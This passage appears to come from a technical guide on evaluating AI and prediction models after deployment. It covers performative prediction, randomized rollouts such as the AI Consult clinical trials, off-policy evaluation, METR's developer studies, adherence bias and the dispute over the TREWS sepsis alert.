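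Checking *calibration*, meaning whether 40% of the people given a 40% risk have the outcome, does not distinguish a harmful model from a helpful one. In both invented cases, the model predicts 40% for a group whose rate becomes 20%, because of harm in one case and benefit in the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment either did not change treatment or changed it only where it made no difference. Requiring a model to stay calibrated would therefore reject every model that helped. The researchers recommend giving a random selection of caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

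### What retraining can and cannot fix

Developers often respond to declining accuracy by retraining on newer data. In the heart example, suppose that doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The first model predicts a 40% risk for the high-risk group, doctors treat them, and the group's rate falls to 20%. A model trained on those results predicts 20%, so doctors stop treating the group and its rate returns to 40%. The next model predicts 40% again, and the cycle repeats. Retraining the radiotherapy model instead preserves the harm. The new model correctly predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital keeps withholding treatment, and further retraining produces the same prediction.

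Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such feedback. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank may charge a borrower more interest because it predicts a high risk of default, and the higher payments may then make default more likely. If θ stands for a model's settings and 𝒟(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using it, the model's performative risk is

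PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from 𝒟(θ)

Here Z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ measures the prediction error. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts that the outcome has probability ½ + θX, and the actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The term εθX is the prediction's effect on the outcome. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. Training on data collected before the model is used gives θ = 0.2. Repeated retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to 0.25. When X is +1, this stable model predicts 75%, and the outcome happens 75% of the time.

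Yet the optimal model has θ = ⅓. It predicts 83% for an outcome that happens 77% of the time, but its average squared error is lower because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes easier to predict. If the outcome were loan default, the model would lower its error partly by causing more defaults among high-risk borrowers. Neither stability nor low error measures whether people are better off.

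Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is suitably curved and small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. The 30% rule for heart patients violates the second condition, because lowering a prediction from 31% to 29% doubles the rate of heart attacks. The theory also requires that a model produce the same data whenever it is used, which isn't true if doctors gradually learn to ignore its alerts. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends the study of stability to retraining language models.

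### Why the people at highest risk may benefit least

A common way to allocate help is to predict who will do badly and help them first. This works if the action removes a similar fraction of everyone's risk. A drug that cuts risk by a quarter lowers it by ten percentage points for someone at 40%, but by only two for someone at 8%. But other actions work best on people who are already close to a good outcome.

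*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied reminders to renew financial aid applications in New York. In a 2017 experiment, half of 25,167 community-college students were randomly assigned to receive extra texts and emails. The reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. In an experiment with 40,638 students the following year, the reminders raised the share from 38% to 50%.

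Because students were assigned reminders at random, Athey and colleagues could use the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only half the students, under different ways of choosing that half.

| Half of students reminded | Share of the full benefit achieved |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Chosen at random | About half |
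| Largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effects according to a simpler model | About 75% |

Targeting the students who seemed to need help most was worse than choosing at random. A likely reason is that students who were very unlikely to file were also hard to persuade. Even targeting the students most likely to file worked well.

A causal forest combines many decision trees built to separate students who respond differently to a reminder. The simpler model first predicts each student's chance of filing without a reminder, then assumes that a reminder adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds. Under that assumption, the effect is largest for students with about a 50% chance of filing. For example, adding 0.3 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance by about seven percentage points, but a 5% or 95% chance by less than two. The simpler model may have done better because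 individual effects were hard to estimate even with this many students.

These results count every application equally. A college might still prioritize the students least likely to file if it thought they needed the money more, but this would produce fewer applications.

Research on customer retention also casts doubt on targeting by risk. Companies often offer incentives to the customers they think are most likely to leave. Eva Ascarza's 2018 paper *Retention Futility* used field experiments to compare this practice with targeting customers by how much the offer would change their behaviour, which marketers call "lift". Athey and colleagues report that targeting by risk did considerably worse.

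Contacting customers can even make them more likely to leave. In an earlier experiment by Ascarza and colleagues, described by PR Newswire, a South American wireless company randomly selected customers from a group of 65,000 and recommended plans that should have saved them money based on their past use. Within three months, 10% of the customers who received a recommendation had left, compared with 6% of the others. A model that accurately predicted the savings would not have revealed this effect.

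### When a biased score is good enough

An inaccurate estimate of an effect can still lead to the right decision. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021), Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that the estimate only needs to rank the available options correctly. In an invented example, a reminder would help three groups by 8, 5 and 1 percentage points, but confounding in the log makes the benefits look like 14, 9 and 3. If there is only enough money for one group, choosing the group with the highest biased estimate is still the right decision.

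A biased score can do better than an unbiased but very noisy one. In the student-aid experiment, when the colleges could remind a large share of students, reminding those predicted to be most likely to file worked better than choosing students with the causal forest, even though the prediction did not estimate the effect of a reminder.

A log alone cannot show whether the ranking is right, which weakens this argument. Before the experiment, targeting either the students least likely to file or those most likely to file would have seemed reasonable, but one choice would have worked well and the other badly. Even a correct ranking doesn't show where to stop sending reminders. If a reminder is worth its cost only when it helps by at least two points, relying on the biased estimates would mean wrongly including the third group. And if the true effects were 2, −1 and −5, the ranking would be the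 same, but reminders would harm two of the three groups. Fernández-Loría and Provost do not suggest abandoning experiments.

### Writing down the question before opening the data

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend specifying, when planning a model, what it should predict, for whom and under which treatments. This also helps with deployment data. Suppose a hospital's AI system flags patients likely to be readmitted soon after going home, so that a nurse can phone them.

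1. State the decision. If the hospital only wants to know how many beds to keep free, it needs the risk under current practice. If it wants to know whom to phone, it needs a causal estimate.
2. Describe the options precisely. "A nurse phones within two days" and "nobody phones" are clearer than "follow-up" and "no follow-up". A question about showing the flag needs different options, and should name the version of the model.
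3. Define the population as the patients for whom both options are possible and somebody has to choose.
4. Set the starting time at the moment of decision, which here is discharge. Use only predictors available by then, and count outcomes from then for everyone. Patients who return on the first day, before a nurse could phone, should not automatically count as evidence against not phoning.
5. Choose an outcome and a period that matter for the decision. Readmission alone would make a patient who dies at home look like a success, so the hospital might count readmission or death within 30 days.
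6. Choose the quantity. If nurses have time to phone only some patients, the hospital needs the benefit of a call for each kind of patient.
7. Write down how nurses chose whom to phone in the past, which patients are missing from the log, and what could have influenced both the call and the outcome. If the log lacks an important confounder, look for another source of evidence before fitting a model.

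The hospital then needs to estimate how much a nurse's call within two days of going home, compared with no call, would reduce an adult patient's chance of readmission or death within 30 days, given the patient's age, diagnosis and number of earlier admissions.

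## Randomizing AI outputs in live use

Estimating the effect of a nurse's call from the hospital's log requires that the log record everything that led nurses to phone some patients and not others. Random assignment removes that requirement, because a random number generator's choice of who gets a call cannot depend on how frail a patient looked or on anything else, recorded or not. In the causal diagram, randomizing deletes every arrow into the action. The average outcome among patients assigned a call then estimates E[Y(1)], and the average among the others estimates E[Y(0)].

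Chance can still put more of the sickest patients in one group, but the likely size of that error can be calculated. With 1,000 patients in each group and 20% of patients returning or dying, the groups' rates would differ by more than 3.5 percentage points only about one time in twenty if the call had no effect. Unlike confounding, this error shrinks as the number of patients grows.

Hospitals can seldom randomize treatment itself, because doctors and nurses want to make that decision themselves. They can more easily randomize whether the nurse sees the AI system's flag. Comparing the two groups then gives the effect of showing the flag.

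### Choosing what to randomize

Researchers can randomize by response, case, user, clinician or whole site. The smaller the unit, the more there are to compare in the same amount of data, but an output's effects often last beyond the case in which it appeared.

| Unit | When it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The effect ends with the reply | The reply changes what the user asks next |
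| Case | People treat each case afresh | Lessons from one case carry over to others |
| User or clinician | People learn from the tool but work separately | Colleagues share advice and patients |
| Site | A whole team has to change how it works | There are few sites, and they differ a lot |

AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, shows why the unit of randomization matters. During a visit, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) found that, among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red signal gradually fell from 45% to 35% in under three months. If Penda had randomized visits, clinicians would have applied what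 they had learned from the alerts to visits without them, and the comparison would have missed part of the benefit.

Randomizing clinicians does not prevent *contamination*, in which the comparison group gets some of the benefit indirectly. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Contamination usually makes a helpful tool look less helpful, but it was probably small here. Penda ran the tool in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access, logging the alerts but hiding them, and the share of those clinicians' visits that started with a red signal stayed at 45–50%.

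Larger units also carry less information than the number of patients suggests, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Statisticians call the group that shares an assignment a cluster. If each cluster has m patients and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters, the required sample grows by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

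Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, planned a trial of AI Consult with about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which made their target of 9,000 patients equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones. These figures imply that ρ was only about 0.006. If Penda had instead randomized its 16 clinics, with the same ρ, the design effect would have been about 4.2 and the 9,000 patients would have been equivalent to about 2,200 independent ones. Enrolling more patients at each clinic would not have helped much, since 16 clusters can never be equivalent to more than 16/ρ independent patients, or about 2,800. With only one clinic using the tool and one without it, no number of patients can separate the effect of the tool from the differences between the clinics.

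### Choosing the comparison

Because an effect is relative to an alternative, a developer deciding whether to release a new version should randomize between the old and new versions. A trial against no AI could show a benefit that the old version already provides. The measured difference also reflects anything else that only one group receives, such as training or reminders to use the tool.

Some studies compare the same case before and after an AI output. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading a language model's feedback. On-site physicians then assessed both plans without knowing which was which. Comparing two plans for the same patient removes differences between patients, but each patient receives only one plan, so the design cannot compare patient outcomes under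 the two plans. Workers might also draft less carefully if they know feedback is coming.

Results from a short study may not reflect an alert's lasting effect, because people may pay close attention to a new alert and later ignore it (a *novelty effect*), or they may need weeks to learn how to use it. Reporting results by time since the start can reveal either pattern.

### Counting people in the group they were assigned to

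After randomizing, an analyst should compare everyone assigned the output with everyone assigned the alternative, which is called *intention-to-treat analysis*. Suppose nurses see a flag for a random half of patients and phone 60% of the flagged ones. Dropping the other 40% as "untreated" would bring back the confounding that randomizing removed, because nurses would have selected the patients left in the flagged group, while the unflagged group would still include everyone assigned to it.

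As in the invented hospital, people who ignore the output dilute its measured effect. Estimating the effect of following the output requires further assumptions, such as those needed to use the random assignment as an instrumental variable.

Missing outcomes can also bias a randomized comparison. *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) notes that random assignment alone can often identify an intention-to-treat effect, but only if nobody is lost to follow-up. If patients who did badly under one system are harder to reach by phone, that system will look better than it was.

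### AI Consult's first study

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Most were clinical officers, who complete three years of training and an internship and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Some had left by the time the rollout began, leaving 57 clinicians with access and 49 without.

The study's headline total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. The paper lists 20,589 visits for the AI group, while OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859. The larger figure produces the headline total, so somebody probably swapped two digits. This doesn't affect the main findings, which come from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

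A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Korom and colleagues also report that the tool would prevent about one treatment error in every 14 visits. These figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it.

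In February, while Penda was still fixing the software, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 3% higher to 11% lower. The reduction grew after that, which is the opposite of a novelty effect, but practice was not the only cause. Penda had made the tool faster. Managers had also begun coaching clinicians who ignored red signals and telling each clinician in the AI group how their record compared with their peers'. The March and April results therefore show the combined effect of the tool and the managers' campaign. Coaching without AI might have prevented some of the same errors.

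Treatment errors were also 18% lower in the AI group among visits with at least one red signal, but this result is harder to interpret. Users had learned from the tool to avoid red signals, so the visits that still had them were no longer comparable between the groups. The difference therefore may not mean that the tool helps most when it shows a red signal.

The raters also saw only what clinicians wrote down. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore reflect fuller notes. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

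### The 2026 trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran a trial to test whether AI Consult helped patients. They enrolled patients at 16 Penda clinics from April 22 to July 16, 2025. A statistician randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it, and 9,691 patients took part. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events.

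Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The tool had clearer effects on records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating from the panel were 74% higher with AI for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. Improvements like these may not mean better health. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents.

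Officers often did not follow the advice in full. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4% of them. Unlike in the earlier rollout, nobody offered incentives to use the tool. Greater adherence might have produced a larger effect, but the trial did not randomize adherence.

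The earlier rollout may also have hidden some of the benefit. It took place in the same chain of clinics and ended four days before the trial began. If the trial assigned officers at random without regard to their earlier groups, about half the control officers who had taken part in the rollout had just spent 11 weeks learning from AI Consult.

Agweyu and colleagues describe their main analysis as intention-to-treat, and they grouped patients by their officer's assignment. But the flow chart shows that they excluded 889 patients for reasons such as seeing officers from both groups, and later another 254 who saw several officers from the same group. Shift changes probably explain many of these visits, but if an alert sometimes led an officer to call in a colleague, the exclusions depended on the AI's output. They also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group.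 These losses are small relative to the 9,691 patients, but less so relative to the roughly 100 failures in each group.

### Why the raw rates and the odds ratio point in opposite directions

The adjusted analysis let the underlying failure rate vary by clinic and by officer, while the raw percentages pool everyone. This matters because the mix of clinics differed greatly between the groups. The Pipeline clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, Zimmerman 401 and 1,088, and Kawangware 24 and 329. In the 2025 study, Penda split the clinicians into groups within each clinic, but the trial's description of its random draw does not mention clinics.

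Suppose AI cuts the failure rate by a quarter at each of two clinics, but most of the AI patients attend the clinic where failures are more common. Because of this uneven mix, AI patients could have a higher failure rate than other patients when the two clinics' data are combined.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 28 in 2,800 (1%) | 9 in 1,200 (0.75%) |
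| High-risk clinic | 48 in 1,200 (4%) | 84 in 2,800 (3%) |
| Both clinics | 76 in 4,000 (1.9%) | 93 in 4,000 (2.3%) |

The odds ratio is about 0.75 within each clinic but 1.23 when the two clinics are pooled. The pooled result is confounded by clinic despite randomization, because there were too few clinicians for chance to balance the clinics. Randomization removes confounding on average across possible assignments, but any single assignment can leave an imbalance.

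In the real trial, the raw odds ratio was 1.08. If the adjusted ratio of 0.77 is right, about 2.8% of the AI group would have had treatment failures without the tool, compared with 2.0% of the control group. About 38% of the AI patients would have to change clinics to match the control group's mix, so the mix of clinics could explain this 0.8-point gap only if clinics with a surplus of AI patients had failure rates about two points higher, on average, than clinics with a surplus of control patients. That is possible, but it is a large difference when the overall rate is 2.1%. Agweyu and colleagues do not report failures by clinic or explain the reversal, so the clinic mix is a likely but unproven cause.

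How the analysis weights officers could also contribute. Raw percentages count every patient equally, while the model gives less weight to each extra patient of a busy officer. If a few busy officers in the AI group had patients who often did badly, they would raise the raw rate more than the adjusted one. Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) recommend in *CRT-Estimands Framework* that researchers state whether patients or clusters count equally, and whether they compare outcomes within clusters or across everyone.

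That second choice matters for odds ratios even without confounding. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) gives an invented example with two equal-sized groups of patients. A treatment raises the risk of death from 10% to 50% in one group and from 50% to 90% in the other. The odds ratio is 9 in each group but 5.4 for all patients together, whose risk rises from 30% to 70%. The risk difference is 40 percentage points in each group and overall. Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio *non-collapsibility*.

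Non-collapsibility cannot explain the trial's reversal. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) explains that it moves an odds ratio towards 1 but never past it, while confounding can do both. The shift is also tiny when outcomes are rare. If the two invented clinics had each split their patients evenly, the combined odds ratio would still have been about 0.75. The trial's risk difference, which is collapsible, also changed sign, from about 1.5 more failures per 1,000 patients with AI in the raw figures to five fewer in the model's estimate.

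Neither estimate is precise. Even without allowing for clusters, the raw difference is compatible with anything from four fewer failures per 1,000 to seven more. The model's adjusted estimate is compatible with 13 fewer to one more. It is the better guide because it accounts for the clinics, but it does not rule out that the tool has no benefit. The estimate favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

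The trial was too small for the effect it seems to have found. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a failure rate from p₁ to p₂, the usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × design effect

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. With a design effect of 1.5, the formula gives about 7,000 patients in total, before allowing for dropouts. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would require about 32,000 patients, and a fall to 1.8% about 220,000. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting modest effects on rarer events, such as hospitalization and death, would require over 100,000. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, said about 139,000 in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

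### Learning from small random variations

An organization that cannot run a large trial for every change can add a little randomness to normal use. The system chooses at random among acceptable outputs and logs the probability of choosing the one it showed. Analysts can later use this log to estimate how a different rule for choosing outputs would have performed, a method called *off-policy evaluation*.

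Let p(a | x) be the logged probability of output a in context x, and let π(a | x) be its probability under the new rule, or *policy*. The inverse-propensity estimate of the new policy's value is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)] · Yᵢ

The fraction is a weight, so an output that the new policy would show twice as often counts twice, and one that it would never show doesn't count. This gives the right answer on average, because an output's probability of appearing in the log cancels the p in its weight.

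Suppose an AI system gives each of 2,000 patients either short or detailed instructions when they leave hospital. It chooses at random, but severely ill patients have a higher chance of getting the detailed version. A good outcome means no readmission. The numbers are invented.

| | Chance of detailed version | Good outcomes, short | Good outcomes, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 810 of 900 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
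| Severe | 50% | 300 of 500 (60%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| All | | 1,110 of 1,400 (79%) | 445 of 600 (74%) |

The bottom row makes the detailed version look worse. To estimate the value of always showing it, we weight each mild patient who saw it by 1/0.1 = 10 and each severe one by 1/0.5 = 2. The estimate is (95 × 10 + 350 × 2) / 2,000 = 82.5%. The same method gives 75% for always showing the short version. It also works for policies that nobody has tried, and gives 80% for showing the detailed version only to severe patients.

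Large weights make the estimate noisy. The standard error of the 82.5% is about 4.9 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if all 2,000 patients had received the detailed version. Most of the noise comes from chance variation in how many mild patients see that version. If 120 had seen it instead of 100, their weights would have added up to 1,200, although there are only 1,000 mild patients. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n largely corrects this and cuts the standard error to about 1.6 points, but adds a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

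The weights also provide a check on the log, because they should average about 1. A very different average suggests that the log contains the wrong probabilities. No correction helps where there is no overlap. The system has to save the probability when it makes the choice, because recomputing it months later with an updated model would give the probability for a different system.

### Can a language model's own randomness do this?

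A language model draws its response at random one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(response | prompt) = ∏ₜ p(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

Given everything the model read, this randomness does not depend on anything the user left out of the prompt, so it works like random assignment. Analysts could put these probabilities into the inverse-propensity formula, but the weights for whole responses are nearly useless unless the new model is almost identical to the old one. If each token in a 200-token response is 5% more likely under the new model, the response gets a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If each is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A handful of responses would therefore determine the estimate. In a conversation, the weights for successive replies also multiply.

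Developers may also remove most of the randomness. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.1 makes them about 98% and 2%. AI Consult used a temperature of 0.1 in the 2026 trial, which suits a medical tool but leaves little variation to learn from.

The logged probabilities can also be wrong, because software may report the values from before it applied the temperature or excluded unlikely tokens. If a filter blocks some responses, or users regenerate until they get one they like, the logged response is no longer a simple draw from the model.

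A more practical approach is to randomize a choice with few options, such as which of two instructions the model receives. The system can also write two responses and toss a coin to decide which one to show. Each response then has a one-half probability of being shown, however unlikely its wording was. To evaluate the policy "show the shorter response", an analyst gives a weight of 2 to cases where the user saw the shorter response and zero to the rest. This method cannot evaluate a model that would have written different responses, so comparing two models still requires randomly assigning users or conversations to each.

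### When people refuse to work without AI

Random assignment only covers people and tasks that enter the experiment. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when measuring how AI tools affect software developers. In its first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

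METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. METR considers these estimates of the true effect unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

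Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were leaving out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI saves 5% of the time on 60 tasks of equal length and 50% on 40 others. The average saving is 23%, but if developers submit only the first 60 tasks, the experiment will measure a saving of only 5%. That estimate is correct for the submitted tasks but understates how much AI speeds up these developers' work overall.

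Dropping a task after learning its assignment is more damaging, because it makes the two groups of tasks differ. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that METR had told them to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. Some also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure.

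METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. That is reasonable if developers withheld the tasks on which AI helps most. But they chose which tasks to withhold based on how much they expected AI to help, and METR's first study found such expectations unreliable. Developers in that study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, so that more people will accept working without AI. It could also give everyone fixed tasks, so that developers couldn't choose what to submit, but those tasks might not resemble their normal work. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody could then hold back particular tasks, but there would be far fewer units to compare. Recruitment would also be harder, because a developer who won't do half their work without AI is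 even less likely to agree to do all of it without AI.

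## Separating the recommendation from the decision to follow it

Randomizing an output determines who sees it, but people still choose whether to follow it. Comparing cases where they followed it with cases where they didn't can therefore mislead, even in a randomized trial.

### Patients who took their placebo lived longer

The best-known demonstration comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial that in 1966 began enrolling men who had survived a heart attack. It compared several drugs, including clofibrate, with a placebo. Five-year mortality was 20.0% with clofibrate and 20.9% with the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

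The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* reports death rates by adherence in a placebo-controlled trial of clofibrate. Among men assigned clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their pills died within five years, compared with 24.6% of the others. The gap was even larger in the placebo group, at 15.1% compared with 28.2%, so the gap in the clofibrate group is not by itself evidence that the drug worked.

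A placebo is very unlikely to prevent 13 deaths per 100 men. The men who took their pills must have differed from those who didn't, perhaps because they had healthier habits or because worsening illness made others stop. This is called *adherence bias*. The gap was even larger in the placebo group of an aspirin trial, where 5.1% of good adherers died, compared with 22.0% of poor adherers. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study in which people who took their pills reliably also had fewer car and workplace accidents.

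In 1980, the original researchers adjusted for 40 traits recorded at the start of the trial, but the placebo gap fell only from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points. Many trial experts concluded that nobody could correct for adherence. *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2016) challenged that conclusion. The original researchers had counted a missed visit as taking no pills, although men often missed visits shortly before they died. When Murray and Hernán handled missed visits differently, the gap was 11.0 points, or 7.0 after adjusting for the starting traits. They then also adjusted for what happened during the trial, such as heart failure and angina, and the gap shrank to 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0).

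Murray and Hernán's second analysis, *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018), gave estimates from −0.7 to 4.5 points, with wide confidence intervals. Adjustment can therefore remove much of the bias when researchers have repeatedly recorded why people might stop treatment. Murray and Hernán could also check their method on the placebo group, where they knew the answer should be about zero. Analysts of AI logs seldom have such records or a group for which they know the answer.

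### The dispute over a sepsis alert

The same problem arose with TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis. Roy Adams and others studied its use in 590,736 patients at five hospitals (*Nature Medicine*, 2022). Their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before their first antibiotics. Staff confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them. After adjustment for recorded differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among these patients than among the other 2,657.

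Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, objected that staff who already suspected sepsis would be quick both to confirm the alert and to treat the patient. To show how much this could matter, they applied a useless alert, which went off at a random time after the patient arrived, to old records from two health systems. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. The researchers placed 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L in a "study" group and everyone else in a "control" group.

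Mortality was 3.3% in the study group and 6.4% in the control group at one health system, and 3.6% and 5.1% at the other. The alert never existed, so it could not have lowered mortality. The difference disappeared once Nemati and colleagues adjusted for whether patients had a lactate result.

Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'*, replied that the imaginary alert had the bias built in, because lactate results determined who entered the study group. They reported how often real staff had ordered tests and treatment before the alert:

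| Ordered before the alert | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood culture | 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

Adjusting for these orders, and for how busy the unit was, reduced the mortality difference to 2.73 points (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 4.52).

The reply shows that the imaginary alert exaggerated the problem, but it also confirms that staff were quicker to confirm alerts for patients they were already treating as possible sepsis cases. An order is a crude measure of suspicion because the records don't show whether a doctor ordered a blood culture as routine or in alarm. Some of the remaining 2.73 points could therefore still be due to confounding, though nobody has shown how much. People on both sides had commercial ties. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded the startup Healcisio, and Saria was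 affiliated with Bayesian Health.

Even a perfect adjustment would give the effect of confirming an alert promptly, which differs from the effect of installing TREWS because some staff would have treated their patients just as fast without the system. Later accounts can omit these distinctions. For example, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, states that acting on the alerts within three hours reduced mortality by 3.3 percentage points.

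Comparing patients by the group they were assigned to avoids the dispute. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a cluster-randomized trial of a different sepsis alert at a Thai hospital. In the alert group, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% in the control group.

### Dividing one effect by another

Analysts can also use random assignment as an *instrument* to estimate the effect of following an output. An instrument changes the action, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through the action.

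In this invented example, a hospital has 2,000 patients and shows doctors an AI output recommending a precaution for a random half of them. Of the 1,000 patients whose output is hidden, 120 (12%) have a bad outcome, compared with 100 (10%) of the 1,000 whose output is shown. Doctors follow the output for 400 of the patients in the shown group, and no doctor takes the precaution without seeing the output.

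Showing the output prevented 20 bad outcomes. If it affected patients only through the precaution, it did nothing for the 600 whose doctors ignored it, so all 20 must have been among the other 400. That is a benefit of five percentage points. With A = 1 when the output is shown and D = 1 when the doctor takes the precaution, the calculation is

effect of following = (E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]) / (E[D | A = 1] − E[D | A = 0]) = (10% − 12%) / (40% − 0%) = −5 points

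Suppose that 24 of the 400 patients whose doctors followed the output did badly (6%), compared with 76 of the other 600 (12.7%), a naive benefit of 6.7 points. Because of randomization, the hidden group should also contain about 600 patients whose doctors would have ignored the output, and about 76 of them should do badly. That leaves about 44 of the hidden group's 120 bad outcomes for the other 400, a rate of 11%. The naive comparison overstates the benefit by about 1.7 points because it uses 12.7% as the baseline instead of 11%.

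| | Doctor would follow | Doctor would not follow | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output hidden | 44 in 400 (11%) | 76 in 600 (12.7%) | 120 in 1,000 (12%) |
| Output shown | 24 in 400 (6%) | 76 in 600 (12.7%) | 100 in 1,000 (10%) |

Doctors tended to follow the output for patients who were already at slightly lower risk, 11% instead of 12.7%.

Some people take the recommended action without being told to. The formula still works, but the result applies to *compliers* alone, the cases where the person takes the recommended action only if shown the output. Assignment makes no difference in cases where the person would act either way or would never act, so the difference in actions is the share of compliers, and the difference in outcomes is that share multiplied by their average effect. If doctors would have taken the precaution for 15% of patients unprompted, compliers would be 25% of patients,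 and dividing the 2-point difference in outcomes by 0.25 would give an effect of 8 points among them.

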